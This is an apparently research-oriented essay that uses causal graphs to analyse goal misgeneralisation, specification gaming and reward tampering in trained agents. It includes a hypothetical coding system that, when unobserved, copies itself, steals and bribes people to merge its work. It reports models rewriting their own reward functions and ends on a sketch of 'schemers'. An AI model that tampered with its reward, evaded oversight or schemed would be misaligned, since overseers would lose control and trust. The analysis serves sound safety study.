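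A coin-seeker always chooses $D = K$, and a wall-seeker always chooses $D = W$. In training both earn a reward of 1 in every level, so a training process that compares policies by their reward does not favour either. After deployment the coin-seeker still earns 1, but the wall-seeker earns 0.1 on average.

Write $\tilde K$ for the rule that places the coin and $J(\pi, \tilde K)$ for the average reward of a policy $\pi$ under that rule. Training looks for a policy $\pi_{\text{train}}$ that maximises $J(\pi, \tilde K_{\text{train}})$. The deployed system earns

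$$J(\pi_{\text{train}}, \tilde K_{\text{deploy}}),$$

which combines the old policy with the new rule. The mechanised graph of training has an arrow $\tilde K \to \tilde D$, because a different placement rule would have changed which policies were optimal. Freezing the policy removes this arrow. If training continued after deployment, the arrow would remain, and the wall-seeker would lose reward until training changed it.

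### Regime variables and selection nodes

An ordinary causal graph describes one set of mechanisms, so we need an extra node to show that there are two. Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, uses a regime indicator, a variable with no probability distribution that only records which conditions apply. In a medical example, the indicator $F_T$ has one value if doctors give a treatment $T$, another if they give the control treatment, and a third if some outside process decides. The assumption

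$$Y \perp F_T \mid T$$

means that once we know which treatment a patient had, it makes no further difference to the response $Y$ how they came to have it. In the graph, this assumption is the absence of an arrow from $F_T$ to $Y$. Dawid warns that it is often hard to justify.

For the coins, let $F$ have the values "training" and "deployment", and draw an arrow from $F$ to $K$. The missing arrows matter as much as this one:

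- With no arrow from $F$ to $W$, the walls are where they always were.
- With no arrow from $F$ to $R$, a given destination and coin position earn the same reward in both regimes.
- With no arrow from $F$ to $D$, the agent responds to any given level just as it would have at the end of training.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, use similar nodes to work out when researchers can apply the results of an experiment to a new population that they can only observe. They call this transportability and record the differences between the populations in a "selection diagram". *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) represents the differences by unobserved factors that could cause them. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) shows these factors as square nodes with arrows into the variables they affect.

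One of Pearl and Bareinboim's theorems covers the coins. The effect of an action on an outcome carries over if some set of variables $Z$, which the researchers can observe before the action, separates the selection nodes from the outcome. They can then keep the effect for each value of $Z$ and change only how common each value is:

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z),$$

where the star marks the new population. In the coin game, $Z$ is the coin's position. Going to the wall earns 1 if the coin is there and 0 if it isn't, so the expected reward after deployment is $1 \times 0.1 + 0 \times 0.9 = 0.1$. An engineer who knew the new placement rule could calculate this in advance. However, the training levels could not supply the 0, because the coin was never anywhere else. The engineer has to get it from the reward program.

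### Definitions of the failure

The graph shows what changed but does not determine when a bad result counts as goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues tested their comparison of agents and devices in a small grid, where they treated each accessible square as a possible goal and could calculate the probabilities exactly. A policy that went to the goal's old location had a probability above 0.999 of being an agent. A policy that had memorised one route and moved randomly elsewhere had a probability of about 0.07. They acknowledge that in large environments a useful prior over goals is hard to define and the calculation quickly becomes intractable.

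Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if it meets two conditions. The model must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that people could tune it to do the task well much faster than they could train a model from scratch. Its behaviour must also fit some other goal, meaning that it already performs that other task well without tuning.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, begin with the environment instead of the policy. Given a true goal and a proxy goal, they classify levels by whether the two conflict. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, and $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best true return by more than $C$. A proxy-distinguishing shift raises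 the share of distinguishing levels from $\alpha$ in the training distribution to $\beta$ in the deployment distribution. In the coin game, the levels with the coin away from the wall are distinguishing for any $C$ below 1, so $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 0.9$.

Suppose that after deployment many coins are on high platforms, and reaching them takes a kind of jump the agent never had to learn. The agent runs to the wall as before.

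| | Langosco and colleagues | Shah and colleagues | Abdel Sadek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of failure | Low reward in the new environment | Behaviour does not fit the intended goal | Return falls short of the best possible by a stated amount |
| Evidence of another goal | Behaviour more typical of an agent than a device | Good performance on some other task | Optimal behaviour for a proxy chosen in advance |
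| Evidence of ability | Purposeful behaviour | Quick tuning would be enough to do the intended task | Not required |
| Wall-seeker that cannot make the jump | Goal misgeneralisation | Capability failure | Still a proxy-distinguishing shift |

The last column follows because Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare the agent with the best of all policies, including those it could not carry out. Their definition is the easiest to state in causal terms, since a change in the share of distinguishing levels is a change in the rule that generates levels. But it describes the conditions under which an agent might misgeneralise, so we still have to examine the agent to see whether it did.

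One of Shah and colleagues' examples, Tree Gridworld, involves no change in the environment's mechanisms. An agent gets reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. The agent learns continuously, with no separate deployment. At first it is so bad at chopping that getting better always increases its reward. Once it becomes skilful, it clears the trees and then gets almost no reward for a long time, until it learns to chop sustainably. Shah and colleagues treat everything the agent has experienced so far as its training data, and when it becomes skilful, it has never experienced a forest that it is good at cutting down. The agent's policy is the only mechanism that changes, since the trees follow the same regrowth rule throughout. A regime arrow into the environment would therefore be wrong, and the graph has to show the policy changing the states that the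 agent meets later.

### CoinRun and its successors

In the original CoinRun experiments, Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, and the agents became much better at going for it in the test levels. In a maze game with cheese as the reward, they placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner. The agents kept using location as a guide, though it was now an imperfect proxy, until the region was quite large.

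Abdel Sadek and colleagues offer the partial explanation that training rarely finds an exactly optimal policy. If the coin is away from the wall in 2% of the invented training levels, the wall-seeker earns 0.98 on average. If training stops once a policy is within 0.05 of the optimum, it may stop at the wall-seeker, which will earn 0.1 after deployment. Their first theorem generalises this example. If the share of distinguishing levels $\alpha$ is no larger than the tolerance $\varepsilon$, some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best training return pursues the proxy and does badly after the shift. The theorem proves only that such a policy exists. Training may still find a better one, as it often did in CoinRun when 2% of levels were distinguishing.

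One proposal is to choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the difference between the policy's return and the best possible return in the same level. An adversary picks the levels. If the policy seeks the wall, the adversary picks levels where the coin is somewhere else, and the policy's regret is 1. A policy that seeks the coin has no regret in any level. Because the policy can see the level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the smallest worst-case regret is 0. A policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix of levels, including the mix it meets after deployment.

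The researchers tested both approaches in three grid games. The standard method, domain randomisation, samples training levels from a fixed distribution. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as baselines, and tested the agents on distinguishing levels only.

| Game | True goal | Proxy goal | Share at which the standard method stopped misgeneralising |
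|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

The regret-based methods store the levels in which the agent seems to be doing worst and train on those more often. In the corner game, all of these methods generalised correctly when 1% of training levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. The most flexible method also edits levels to make new ones. When it could calculate the true best return for each level, it was robust in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero. But when it had to estimate the best return from experience, it did worse than domain randomisation in the keys game. The agent is unlikely to get a high return by chance in that game's distinguishing levels,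 so the method underestimated the agent's regret.

When the original distribution contains no distinguishing levels, a method that only replays levels cannot find any. The editing method could still succeed, but only if its edits could create such levels. In causal terms, the adversary succeeds by intervening on the level generator during training, and it can use only the interventions its designers gave it.

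Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is reliable in distinguishing levels. They acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in these unusual levels. If so, the adversary would find the levels where the reward function makes mistakes and train the agent on them. For cases where no distinguishing level is available before deployment, they point to other approaches, such as having the agent recognise an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert for help, as Trinh and colleagues proposed in 2024.

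### What the causal model settles

A reward program is correct only if it also matches the designer's objective outside the training levels. Suppose the designer had written a program that rewards reaching the wall instead of the coin. Both programs would have given the same rewards in training, but after deployment the wall-seeking agent would get 1 from the wall program and 0.1 from the coin program. With the wall program the designer misspecified the reward, and with the coin program the agent misgeneralised. Langosco and colleagues make the same distinction, since a misgeneralising agent scores poorly on its training reward and an agent with a misspecified reward scores well.

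The difference between the two cases therefore depends on what rewards the process would have produced in levels that nobody used. If a program computed the rewards, an engineer can run it on those levels to find out. If people gave the rewards, the engineer has to ask how they would have rated something they never saw, and their answer may depend on how the engineer asks.

The table separates the parts of a claim of goal misgeneralisation that a causal model can express from those that need a further decision.

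| Part of the claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The environment changed | An arrow from the regime variable to one of the environment's variables |
| The policy did not change | No arrow from the regime variable to the decision |
| The reward was correct | Agreement between the implemented and intended rewards in both regimes |
| The result is bad | A threshold for low reward |
| The agent is still competent | A choice of tasks to test, and of how much tuning to allow |
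| The agent pursues another goal | A list of possible goals and a standard for how well one must fit |

The first three rows can also be hard to check, but their meaning is clear. The rest require judgement. If a wall-seeker finds the coin in half of its levels instead of a tenth, one researcher might call it a failure and another a mediocre success. Shah and colleagues call their own definition of capability provisional. Scores for goal-directedness, such as the one MacDermott and colleagues proposed, make the last row more precise but still depend on which variables the modeller lists.

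### Causal confusion

One possible reason for going to the wall is causal confusion, in which a learner mistakes something that accompanies an outcome for its cause. *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence*, a forum discussion, gives the example of a person who wears shorts when they want ice cream. A causal model correctly predicts that making them wear shorts won't make them want ice cream, even if a model based on correlations makes better predictions overall.

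The wall-seeker's mistake is a little different. In training, going to the wall really does produce reward, because the coin is there:

$$P(R = 1 \mid do(D = W)) = 1.$$

An agent that experimented in the training levels by sometimes going elsewhere would only confirm this. The probability falls to 0.1 after deployment, whereas the probability of reward from going to the coin is 1 in both regimes. So a learner could pick out the coin as the stable cause if it had data from regimes with different placement rules. Langosco and colleagues similarly suggest that learning predictors that stay valid across diverse training environments might help a model learn the true cause of its reward.

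The keys game, which Langosco and colleagues also used, does not fit this explanation. The agent gets reward only for opening chests, and each chest needs a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In testing there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It kept pursuing a means after it had stopped being useful. It did not mistake a correlation for a cause, because keys do cause reward, up to the number of chests.

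When the agent runs to the wall, we also can't tell whether it is mistaken about the world or has the wrong goal. It might be looking for coins but fail to recognise one in an unusual place, or it might be looking for walls. A participant in the forum discussion argues that causal confusion and misgeneralisation are much more about capabilities than about alignment, especially for very advanced systems. This is plausible for an agent looking for coins, because better perception would help it, but an agent looking for walls would only get better at reaching them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite a warning by Ngo and colleagues that techniques that make capabilities more robust without preventing goal misgeneralisation could make outcomes worse.

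### Agents that adapt must have learned a causal model

In *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues said that their next post would look at misgeneralisation. When a reader asked where to find it, a reply on the page said that it had been delayed and that most of its content would come from the paper "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models". Their series, the Causal Incentives Working Group's *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, lists five posts, none of them about misgeneralisation.

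The paper does not define goal misgeneralisation, but it does concern agents that keep doing well when the environment changes. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider decisions that do not affect the environment, such as a diagnosis, where the best decision depends on how the environment behaves. They allow local interventions, which change a variable in a way that depends only on its own value, such as moving an object three squares to the left. They also allow random mixtures of these. Their main theorem states that if we know an optimal policy for every such intervention, then for almost all decision problems we can reconstruct two things from the policies alone:

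- the causal graph of all the variables that influence the utility;
- the joint probability distribution of those variables.

"Almost all" excludes finely tuned cases, for example if a variable changes how much the utility varies but not its average.

The proof works by finding the mixtures at which the best decision changes. The following example uses invented numbers. An agent must go either to the wall or to the start of the level without seeing where the coin is. The coin is at the wall with probability $p$ and otherwise at the start. We tell the agent that, with probability $m$, someone will move the coin to the start before it sets off. The coin is then at the wall with probability $(1-m)p$, so an optimal agent goes to the wall as long as this is above one half. If we raise $m$ gradually and the agent switches to the start at $m = 0.375$, then

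$$p = \frac{1}{2(1 - 0.375)} = 0.8.$$

We have learned how the environment places its coins by watching only the agent's choices. An agent that always adapts correctly therefore has this information, although it may not store it in a form we would recognise as a causal model.

A second theorem covers agents that are not quite optimal. Suppose the agent in the example can have a regret of up to 0.1, meaning it loses up to that much expected reward compared with an optimal agent. It may then switch anywhere between $m = 0.31$ and $m = 0.44$, and our estimate of $p$ could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.89. Richens and Everitt prove that when the regret is small, the error in the reconstructed model grows in proportion to it. They also simulated 1,000 randomly generated environments to see how the model's accuracy changed with the agents' regret.

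These results do not directly cover CoinRun, where the agent's actions change what happens next, though Richens and Everitt expect that they could extend the theorems to such tasks. The theorems also require the agent to adapt to a very large set of changes, and they assume it knows which change has occurred. Richens and Everitt defend this assumption by pointing out that adapting to an unknown change is harder, so an agent that can do so needs at least as much knowledge.

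The theorem implies that if an agent has not learned what determines the coins' positions, some change in those positions will make it fail to collect them. It does not imply that an agent with an accurate causal model will seek coins. A third theorem in the paper shows that an accurate model is enough to find optimal policies for any utility function that depends on the model's variables, so an agent could use the same model to seek coins or to seek the wall.

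The theorems also cover only variables that influence the utility in question. A robust wall-seeker would have to know how levels get their walls, but it need not know anything about coins. If an agent models one part of its environment well, we may learn something about what matters to it. But most such models would serve many goals, so they are weak evidence for any particular one.

### Predicting a policy from its past behaviour

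We have not observed how most agents behave under every possible intervention. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much we can predict about an agent in a new environment from its behaviour in the training environment. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to an internal causal model that correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in training, and they call such an agent grounded. An agent is weakly predictable if we can rule out at least one of its possible decisions in the new environment, and strongly predictable if we can rule out all but one.

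In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and its goal is the patient's recovery. Recovery also depends on blood pressure $Z$, which is 1 for 40% of the patients in training. After training, the system must treat patients taking a second drug that fixes $Z$ at 1.

| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all training patients who have $Z = 1$ and recover | 0.2 | 0.4 |
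| Possible recovery rate when everyone has $Z = 1$ | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.0 |
| Rate according to one internal model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Rate according to another internal model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

For the 40% of patients who would have had $Z = 1$ anyway, the second drug changes nothing, so the training data determine the results. For the other 60%, the training data do not limit what the agent's model predicts, so its predicted recovery rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, which gives the ranges in the second row. Both internal models in the table fit all the training data. A system with one would choose treatment 1 and a system with the other would choose treatment 0, although both have the goal of patient recovery.

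Bellot and colleagues prove a general condition for ruling out a decision when someone sets a variable to a fixed value. If the agent sees nothing before it decides and $Y$ is either 0 or 1, we can rule out decision $d^*$ if and only if there is some other decision $d$ for which

$$P_d(Y{=}1, z) - P_{d^*}(Y{=}1, z) - \big(1 - P_{d^*}(z)\big) > 0.$$

Each probability is the training probability under the decision in its subscript. For the medical system, the left side is $-0.4$ if we try to rule out treatment 0 and $-0.8$ if we try to rule out treatment 1, so we can't rule out either.

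We can apply the same condition to the coin game. Suppose the coin is at the start of the level in a share $q$ of the training levels and at the wall in the rest, and someone then fixes it at the start. To rule out the agent going to the wall, we need $q - 0 - (1 - q) > 0$, so $q$ must be more than one half. Yet in CoinRun, random placement in only 2% of levels made a large difference. The condition is much stricter because it allows for any internal model that fits the data, including one in which a coin gives no reward if someone has moved it by hand. If we assume that in the agent's model the way a coin gets its position has no such hidden connection to its reward, we can rule out going to the wall for any $q$ above 0. Bellot and colleagues also show that mild assumptions of this kind narrow the ranges in the medical example.

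The ranges also narrow if the agent is grounded in several environments where people have already experimented with some of the variables. If the agent knows only that some mechanism has changed, without knowing how, nobody can rule out any decision from its past behaviour. In one version of the medical example, the system moves to an older population in which 90% of patients have $Z = 1$. Knowing this figure makes some models less favourable to a treatment than others, but still doesn't rule out either treatment.

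All of this assumes that we know the agent's utility. Bellot and colleagues then consider an agent that has internalised a proxy $Y^*$ instead of the intended utility $Y$. If we know nothing about how the two are related, we can't predict any of its choices in the new environment. They suppose that in training, when $Y$ indicates health, $Y^*$ agrees at least 90% of the time. The worst-case advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 then falls from $-0.4$ to $-0.64$, and that of treatment 0 over treatment 1 falls from $-0.8$ to $-0.82$. Here uncertainty about the goal widens a range that was already too wide to rule out either decision.

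### When the goal is underdetermined

Langosco and colleagues compare this problem with inverse reinforcement learning, in which a researcher tries to infer a reward function from behaviour. Some reward functions are equivalent for every purpose, for example if one is twice the other. The difficulty comes from reward functions that lead to the same behaviour in every situation the researcher has seen but to different behaviour elsewhere. In one of their experiments, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When then offered a yellow gem and a red line, the agents chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, a count that excludes trials in which the agent had to pass through the line first. The training reward had not favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network or the training method.

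Parts of a single system can even learn different goals. In the CoinRun agents, the actor, which chooses actions, had learned to move right, while the critic, which estimates future reward, had learned to value the wall at the end of a level. Across 950 images, the critic gave higher values to the end of a level whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor ran straight through it in all 114 cases.

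If we represent the learned goal as a node in a causal graph, the training data may be consistent with several values of that node. Each intervention on the environment can rule out some of these values, as long as the remaining goals would lead to different behaviour under that intervention.

| Level | Agent looking for coins | Agent looking for walls | Agent moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: coin at the wall, at the right-hand end | Wall | Wall | Wall |
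| Coin moved to the middle | Middle | Wall | Wall |
| Coin at the wall, but the wall is permeable | Wall | Wall | Past the wall |

An agent that seeks a high reward signal would match the coin-seeking agent in every row, unless it could tamper with the reward program or believed it could.

The incentive analysis depends on which of these two goals the utility node represents. If it is "reach the coin", no directed path leads from the agent's decision through the reward program to its utility, so the graph rules out an instrumental control incentive on the program. If it is "make the signal high", there may be such a path. A modeller who doesn't know the goal has to draw a diagram for each goal that fits the evidence, and can rule out an incentive only if every diagram rules it out.

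## One diagram for all three kinds of failure

The tampering model of Everitt and colleagues has separate nodes for the intended and the implemented reward but none for the learned goal. The graph of the coin game has a learned policy, but its agent cannot alter the reward program. One graph can cover both if it shows training as a process that takes time. The graph below is an assembly of parts from several published models, and none of the papers behind them proposes it in this form. Its main line is

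$$\Theta_* \to \Theta_t \to R_t \to \pi_t \to A_t \to S_{t+1} \to R_{t+1}, \qquad\text{with}\qquad A_t \to \Theta_{t+1}.$$

The designer's objective $\Theta_*$ shapes the reward program $\Theta_t$, which produces a reward $R_t$. Training uses the reward to update the policy $\pi_t$. The policy picks an action, the action changes the state, and the program scores the new state. An extra arrow runs from the action back to the program. This doesn't create a cycle, because an action can change the program only at later time steps.

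### Where the parts come from

- The tampering model supplies $\Theta_*$, $\Theta_t$ and the arrow from action to program. It also supplies the observation and its parameter $\Theta^O_t$.
- The mechanised graphs of Hammond and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues supply the node for the policy and its dependence on the reward.
- Dawid's regime variable separates training from deployment, with an arrow into the rule that generates states. Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, draw goal misgeneralisation in a similar way, with nodes for the policy, the reward function, the coin's position and the distribution of that position.

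Mechanised graphs do not allow arrows from ordinary variables to mechanisms, which rules out the arrow $R_t \to \pi_t$ if the policy is a mechanism. The combined graph therefore treats the policy as an ordinary variable and the learning algorithm as its mechanism.

Ryan Carey, commenting on a forum version of *Discovering Agents* by Kenton and colleagues, objects, as MacDermott and colleagues do, that the paper doesn't define what makes a variable a mechanism. Kenton and colleagues say that an earlier paper should have drawn a decision rule as a mechanism, but they draw a recommender's model of its user, which Carey considers a mechanism, as an ordinary variable because other variables depend on it. The combined graph here treats the policy and the reward program the same way. The drawback is that it doesn't neatly separate mechanisms from ordinary variables, and Carey notes that the test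 for agents works well on graphs that do.

As in the coin game, the arrow from reward to policy disappears when training ends.

### A signature for each failure

Each failure breaks a different link. The arrow stays in the graph, but what passes along it is not what the designer needs.

| Failure | Link that breaks | What stays intact | How sharp the signature is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | $\Theta_* \to \Theta_1$: the program scores some states wrongly | The agent leaves $\Theta_t$ and $\Theta^O_t$ alone, and its policy earns high observed reward | Sharp, if the designer can say how those states should score |
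| Reward function tampering | $A_t \to \Theta_{t+1}$: the agent changes the program, or avoids a correction, by a route the designer excluded | The relationship between the state and the program's input | Partly sharp: the influence is a causal fact, but the designer decides which routes to exclude |
| Input tampering | $A_t \to \Theta^O_{t+1}$: the agent changes how the input relates to the task | The program | Partly sharp: someone has to choose the relevant features and the acceptable variation |
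| Goal misgeneralisation | $R_t \to \pi_t$: training produces a policy whose goal fits the reward only in training conditions | The program scores states correctly in both regimes, and the agent leaves the reward process alone | A matter of judgement: it needs a list of possible goals and a standard of competence |

A designer can rule out an incentive to tamper by removing a path from the agent's objective. The same approach can't rule out gaming or goal misgeneralisation, because they are failures in links that every trained system needs. Somebody has to specify the reward, and the reward has to shape the policy, so a designer can make these links more reliable but can't remove them.

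Carey, Fox and Everitt attribute the break between reward and policy to the training data. The coin's position causes the reward, but because the position never varied, the data contained no statistical dependence between the two. A learner could not discover the causal arrow, and they conclude from Richens and Everitt's theorem that the learner could not generalise. That conclusion is too strong if it means that no trained policy could have succeeded, because training might still have produced a coin-seeker by chance.

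The link can also break when the data does distinguish the goals. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a grid where apples gave reward, monsters attacked, and shields gave protection but no reward. In 25-step training episodes, monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was useful. In 200-step test episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. It had been rewarded for apples in training and never for shields, but a policy that valued shields too much still did well enough. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, some of which outlasted the monsters, generalised correctly.

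Training can take place through a prompt, without changing a model's weights. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten worked examples of arithmetic expressions with exactly two unknown variables. In each example, the model asked the user for the unknown values and then gave the answer. When an expression had no unknowns, Gopher still asked questions such as "What's 6?" The prompt examples take the place of the training reward in the graph. They were consistent with both "ask for what you need" and "always ask something first".

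### Three agents that deliver a rock

In this example, with invented numbers, three agents behave the same way for three different reasons. Each works in a room with a diamond and a rock, one on the left and one on the right, and can carry one object to the goal area. The designer values the diamond at 1 and the rock at $-1$. In the deployment room the rock is on the left, and all three agents deliver it.

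- The misdirected agent has a reward program with the two values swapped.
- The switch-presser has a program that starts out correct, but its room contains a switch that sets the rock's value to 2. It presses the switch before it delivers the rock.
- The left-taker has a correct program and no switch. In its training rooms the diamond was always on the left, and it learned to take the left object.

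The diamond was on each side equally often in the training rooms of the misdirected agent and the switch-presser. The lower half of the table shows which object each agent would deliver in the deployment room if the designer made one change and retrained the agent.

| | Misdirected agent | Switch-presser | Left-taker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock's value before the agent acts | 1 | $-1$ | $-1$ |
| Observed reward | 1 | 2 | $-1$ |
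| Intended reward | $-1$ | $-1$ | $-1$ |
| Retrained with the correct starting values | Diamond | Rock | Rock |
| Retrained with the switch disconnected | Rock | Diamond | Rock |
| Retrained with the diamond on either side | Rock | Rock | Diamond |

A designer who sees only what arrives in the goal area cannot tell the causes apart. The designer can identify the left-taker by its low reward under its own program, but only if something still computes the reward after deployment. To distinguish the misdirected agent from the switch-presser, the designer needs to know the program's values before the agent acted.

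Each change repairs one link and helps only the agent for which that link was broken. If an agent's failure has only one cause, the change that works therefore identifies it.

When a real system fails, there may be no record of the fact needed to classify the failure. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked about stealing from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. If the tuning included few harmful questions, "give an informative answer" fitted the rewards it received, and the model misgeneralised. But the raters had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the reward was wrong. One of the developers guessed that raters had disagreed about such answers, which would have made the reward noisy. Shah and colleagues leave the case open,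 but a noisy reward would put it somewhere between the misdirected agent and the left-taker.

### Mixed cases

An agent can learn to pursue the reward signal itself. Suppose it learns this goal, instead of delivering the diamond, in training rooms that have no working switch. If the deployment room has a working switch, the agent presses it and delivers the rock. Two links are broken, because the agent got its goal through goal misgeneralisation and then acted on it by tampering. If the switch had already worked in training, only tampering would apply, because pressing it would have earned the most reward there too.

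Shah and colleagues give a hypothetical example with higher stakes. A programming system learns from people's judgements of its pull requests (proposed code changes), and people merge the good ones. The system learns the goal of getting people to click the "merge" button. Once it is confident that its overseers will not notice, it runs illicit copies of itself, steals money and bribes people to click. Shah and colleagues present this as goal misgeneralisation and call its details implausible. The bribery is also tampering if the clicks still affect a reward that trains the system. If training has ended, the bribes still corrupt people's judgement, but there is no reward process left to tamper with.

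A wrong reward and a misgeneralised goal can cancel each other out. Suppose the program has the two values swapped, and the rock is always on the left in training. The agent learns to take the object on the left. In the deployment room the diamond is on the left, so the agent delivers the diamond, for an observed reward of $-1$ and an intended reward of 1. An auditor who checked only the intended reward would find nothing wrong. If the designer then corrected the values and retrained the agent in the same rooms, it would probably learn to take the object on the right, and it would deliver the rock after deployment. The correction would make the result worse unless the designer also varied the positions in training. "Misgeneralised" usually implies that the training reward was correct, but here it means only that the learned goal departs from the implemented reward, whatever the designer wanted.

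Tampering during training also affects later policies, through the path $A_t \to \Theta_{t+1} \to R_{t+1} \to \pi_{t+1}$. Suppose that in 1% of its early episodes an agent accidentally presses the switch and delivers the rock, for a reward of 2. In the rest, it delivers the diamond, for a reward of 1. If each round of training doubles the odds of the higher-reward behaviour, the agent presses the switch in 56% of episodes after seven rounds. Training has strengthened a habit, possibly without giving the policy any plan to get more reward.

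If nobody resets the switch, every later policy learns from a program that values rocks at 2, even a policy that never touches the switch. Considered alone, that policy is gaming a wrong program. If we count the whole training process as one agent, as Kenton and colleagues generally do, the agent has tampered. Under the intended-RF conditions of Everitt and colleagues, the original press is tampering, but the later policy's own actions may satisfy all the conditions.

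Some evidence suggests that gaming during training can lead to tampering. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. The models then rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to. They did this in less than 1% of cases in environments outside the training set, but neither retraining them not to game nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour. In the combined graph, wrong rewards in the early tasks shape a policy, and the policy tampers once it has access to the reward function. The review cautions that this kind of curriculum may not arise naturally, so the result shows that gaming can lead to tampering but not how often this would happen in ordinary training.

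### The 2019 catalogue of safety frameworks

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, drew 13 diagrams of ways to build or train AI systems, so that readers could compare them in one notation. Two of the diagrams show agents that learn what a person wants, $\Theta^H$:

- In reward modelling, the person gives feedback on the agent's past behaviour, and a model trained on that feedback computes the reward.
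- In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the person and the agent act in the same environment. Both try to maximise a reward that only the person knows, and the agent infers it from what the person does.

In reward modelling, the only route from $\Theta^H$ to the reward passes through the feedback. The agent's actions affect the feedback, so the diagram contains the kind of path that makes tampering possible. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an arrow runs directly from $\Theta^H$ to the reward, as in direct learning, so there is no reward program to tamper with.

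Another diagram covers a system that predicts stock prices. If people trust it enough, its prediction that a company's shares will be worthless in a week can bankrupt the company, and the system then gets full reward for an accurate forecast. This fits the pattern of gaming, because the system leaves the reward program and its input unchanged but reaches a state that scores higher than the designer would want. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues describe a remedy, the counterfactual oracle, which gets its reward from a hypothetical world where nobody reads its answer.

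The catalogue does not cover goal misgeneralisation. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* calls an agent's utility "a kind of fiction" after training, because a frozen policy receives no reward. It assumes that the agent will still act as if it were maximising its training reward, an assumption the left-taker violates.

Later work found other limits. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) presents a diagram of an agent with a safety layer, and acknowledges that the diagram fits the same agent without the layer equally well. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) reports that indifference methods, such as those that make an agent indifferent to interruption, were much harder to draw than expected. It suggests using two diagrams for one agent to show more explicitly what the machine learning system does. The combined graph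 shows the learning step, but it has the same weakness as the safety-layer diagram, because its arrows are the same whether the reward program is right or wrong.

### Outer and inner alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) divides the problem without using causal models. In its terms, the base objective is the criterion by which training selects a system. The trained system may itself search through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents internally. Such a system is a mesa-optimiser, and its internal objective is the mesa-objective. Outer alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the programmers' goal and the base objective, and inner alignment is that of closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. These gaps correspond to the links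 $\Theta_* \to \Theta_t$ and $R_t \to \pi_t$.

Their example of an inner gap is similar to CoinRun. An agent gets reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red, so it may learn to go to red objects instead of doors.

A system has a mesa-objective only if it performs this internal search, so the term is narrower than "learned goal". Hubinger and colleagues also define a behavioural objective, which is whatever the system appears to optimise. Even an object that does no search, such as a bottle cap, has one. Shah and colleagues compare three objectives: the one the designers have in mind, the one they use to build the system, and the one its behaviour reveals. A difference between the first two is outer misalignment, and a difference between the last two is inner misalignment.

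Whether tampering is a failure of outer or inner alignment depends on what we call the base objective. Everitt and colleagues count it under outer alignment. This fits if the base objective is the total reward the agent receives, as Hubinger and colleagues say it generally is in reinforcement learning, because the switch-presser maximises that total and the designer still gets a rock. But if the base objective is the formula the designer wrote, with 1 for a diamond and $-1$ for a rock, then the formula was right and the agent departed from it, so the failure is one of inner alignment. Tampering has its own link in the combined graph, so its signature is the same whichever objective we call the base.

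### Selection during training

In late 2025, Mallen and Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model, which concentrates on the step from training to policy. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes an updated version of its causal graph. The nodes are possible consequences of the actions that a "cognitive pattern" inside an AI system chooses, and one of those consequences is that the same pattern influences the system's behaviour in deployment. To predict what training will produce, we ask which patterns act in ways that most help to get them selected. The post gives three prominent answers:

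- Fitness-seekers pursue influence in deployment, or something that leads closely to it, such as reward, for its own sake.
- Schemers pursue influence in deployment as a means to a long-term goal, which could be almost anything.
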